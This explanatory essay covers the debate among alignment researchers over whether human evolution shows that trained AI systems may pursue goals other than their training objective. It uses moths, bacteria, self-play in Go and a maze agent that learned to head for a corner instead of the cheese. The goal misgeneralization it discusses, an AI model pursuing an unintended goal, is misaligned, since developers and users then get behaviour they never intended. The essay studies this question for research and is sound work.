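AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about what evolution implies for AI. According to one influential argument, natural selection selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes by having children or helping relatives, yet few people try to maximize it. People use contraception, and hardly any men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks. By analogy, an AI trained on one objective might end up pursuing something else, especially after its circumstances change.

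One objection is that evolution did not always select for the same traits. When soot darkened English trees, birds ate more of the light-coloured peppered moths and dark ones became common. After the air became cleaner, selection favoured light moths again. Among bacteria like those in the colicin experiment, the population itself causes the reversal, because making a poison helps a bacterium only while its competitors are vulnerable to it.

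According to this objection, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. If a breeder lets only light moths reproduce, genes for light colour have the highest fitness, as genes for dark colour would if the breeder preferred dark moths. It would be odd to say in either case that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The developers of an image classifier, by contrast, use the same criterion throughout training, which is whether the program labels pictures correctly. On this view, such a system should be more likely than humans to keep doing what its training selected for.

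The contrast with a classifier is sound, and it weakens any argument that treats human evolution as a clear example of training on one constant objective. The comparison with a breeder is less convincing, because breeders can choose any colour. In the wild, dark moths spread because birds overlooked them, so the changes in colour all resulted from effects on survival and reproduction. In that sense, reproductive success is closer to a target than darkness or lightness is.

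One reply to the objection is that in reinforcement learning with several agents, as in evolution, the behaviors that succeed change as the other agents change. A tactic in Go may earn rewards early in training because the other networks are weak, and stop earning them once all the networks have learned to defend against it. Evolution therefore differs in this respect from training a classifier, but not from all AI training.

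Selection on the bacteria can turn for and against the poison while the payoffs among the strains stay the same, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play in that game first rewards an agent for switching to paper and later for abandoning it, with no change in the rules. Defenders of the objection answer that a win in Go always means having more territory and only the route to it changes, whereas selection on the bacteria reverses completely. But this compares the rule for winning in Go with the direction of selection in the bacteria. The reply is therefore right on this point, at least for games with cycles.

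A better reason to distinguish Go from human evolution is that the learners differ in what they can represent. A Go network sees the whole board, and the reward repeatedly pushes it towards winning positions. For most of evolutionary history, animals had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could only give them simpler drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that usually led to offspring. This difference would remain even if every selection pressure had been constant.

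More importantly, the reply also argues that the case for misaligned goals doesn't depend on a constant objective. It assumes only that training instils drives because they led to rewarded behaviour at the time, and that the same drives can lead to different results in new circumstances. Broad drives are especially likely to do this, because they leave the individual to work out how to satisfy them. For example, curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but they could lead people to eradicate smallpox only once people understood disease.

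An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its objective is fixed and it faces no shifting opponents. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The rule for earning the reward had never changed, but during training, going to the cheese and going to the upper right corner had earned the same reward.

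Defenders of the objection accept this weaker form of the argument but reject the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect an extreme departure from the intended goal. They argue that people still care about most of what selection favoured, and that most still have or want children. Critics reply that the many men who ignore sperm banks are passing up an enormous gain in fitness. The defenders are comparing modern people's desires with those of their ancestors, while the critics are comparing modern behaviour with what would maximize fitness today. Neither comparison gives an estimate of how far an AI system's goals would depart from its training objective.
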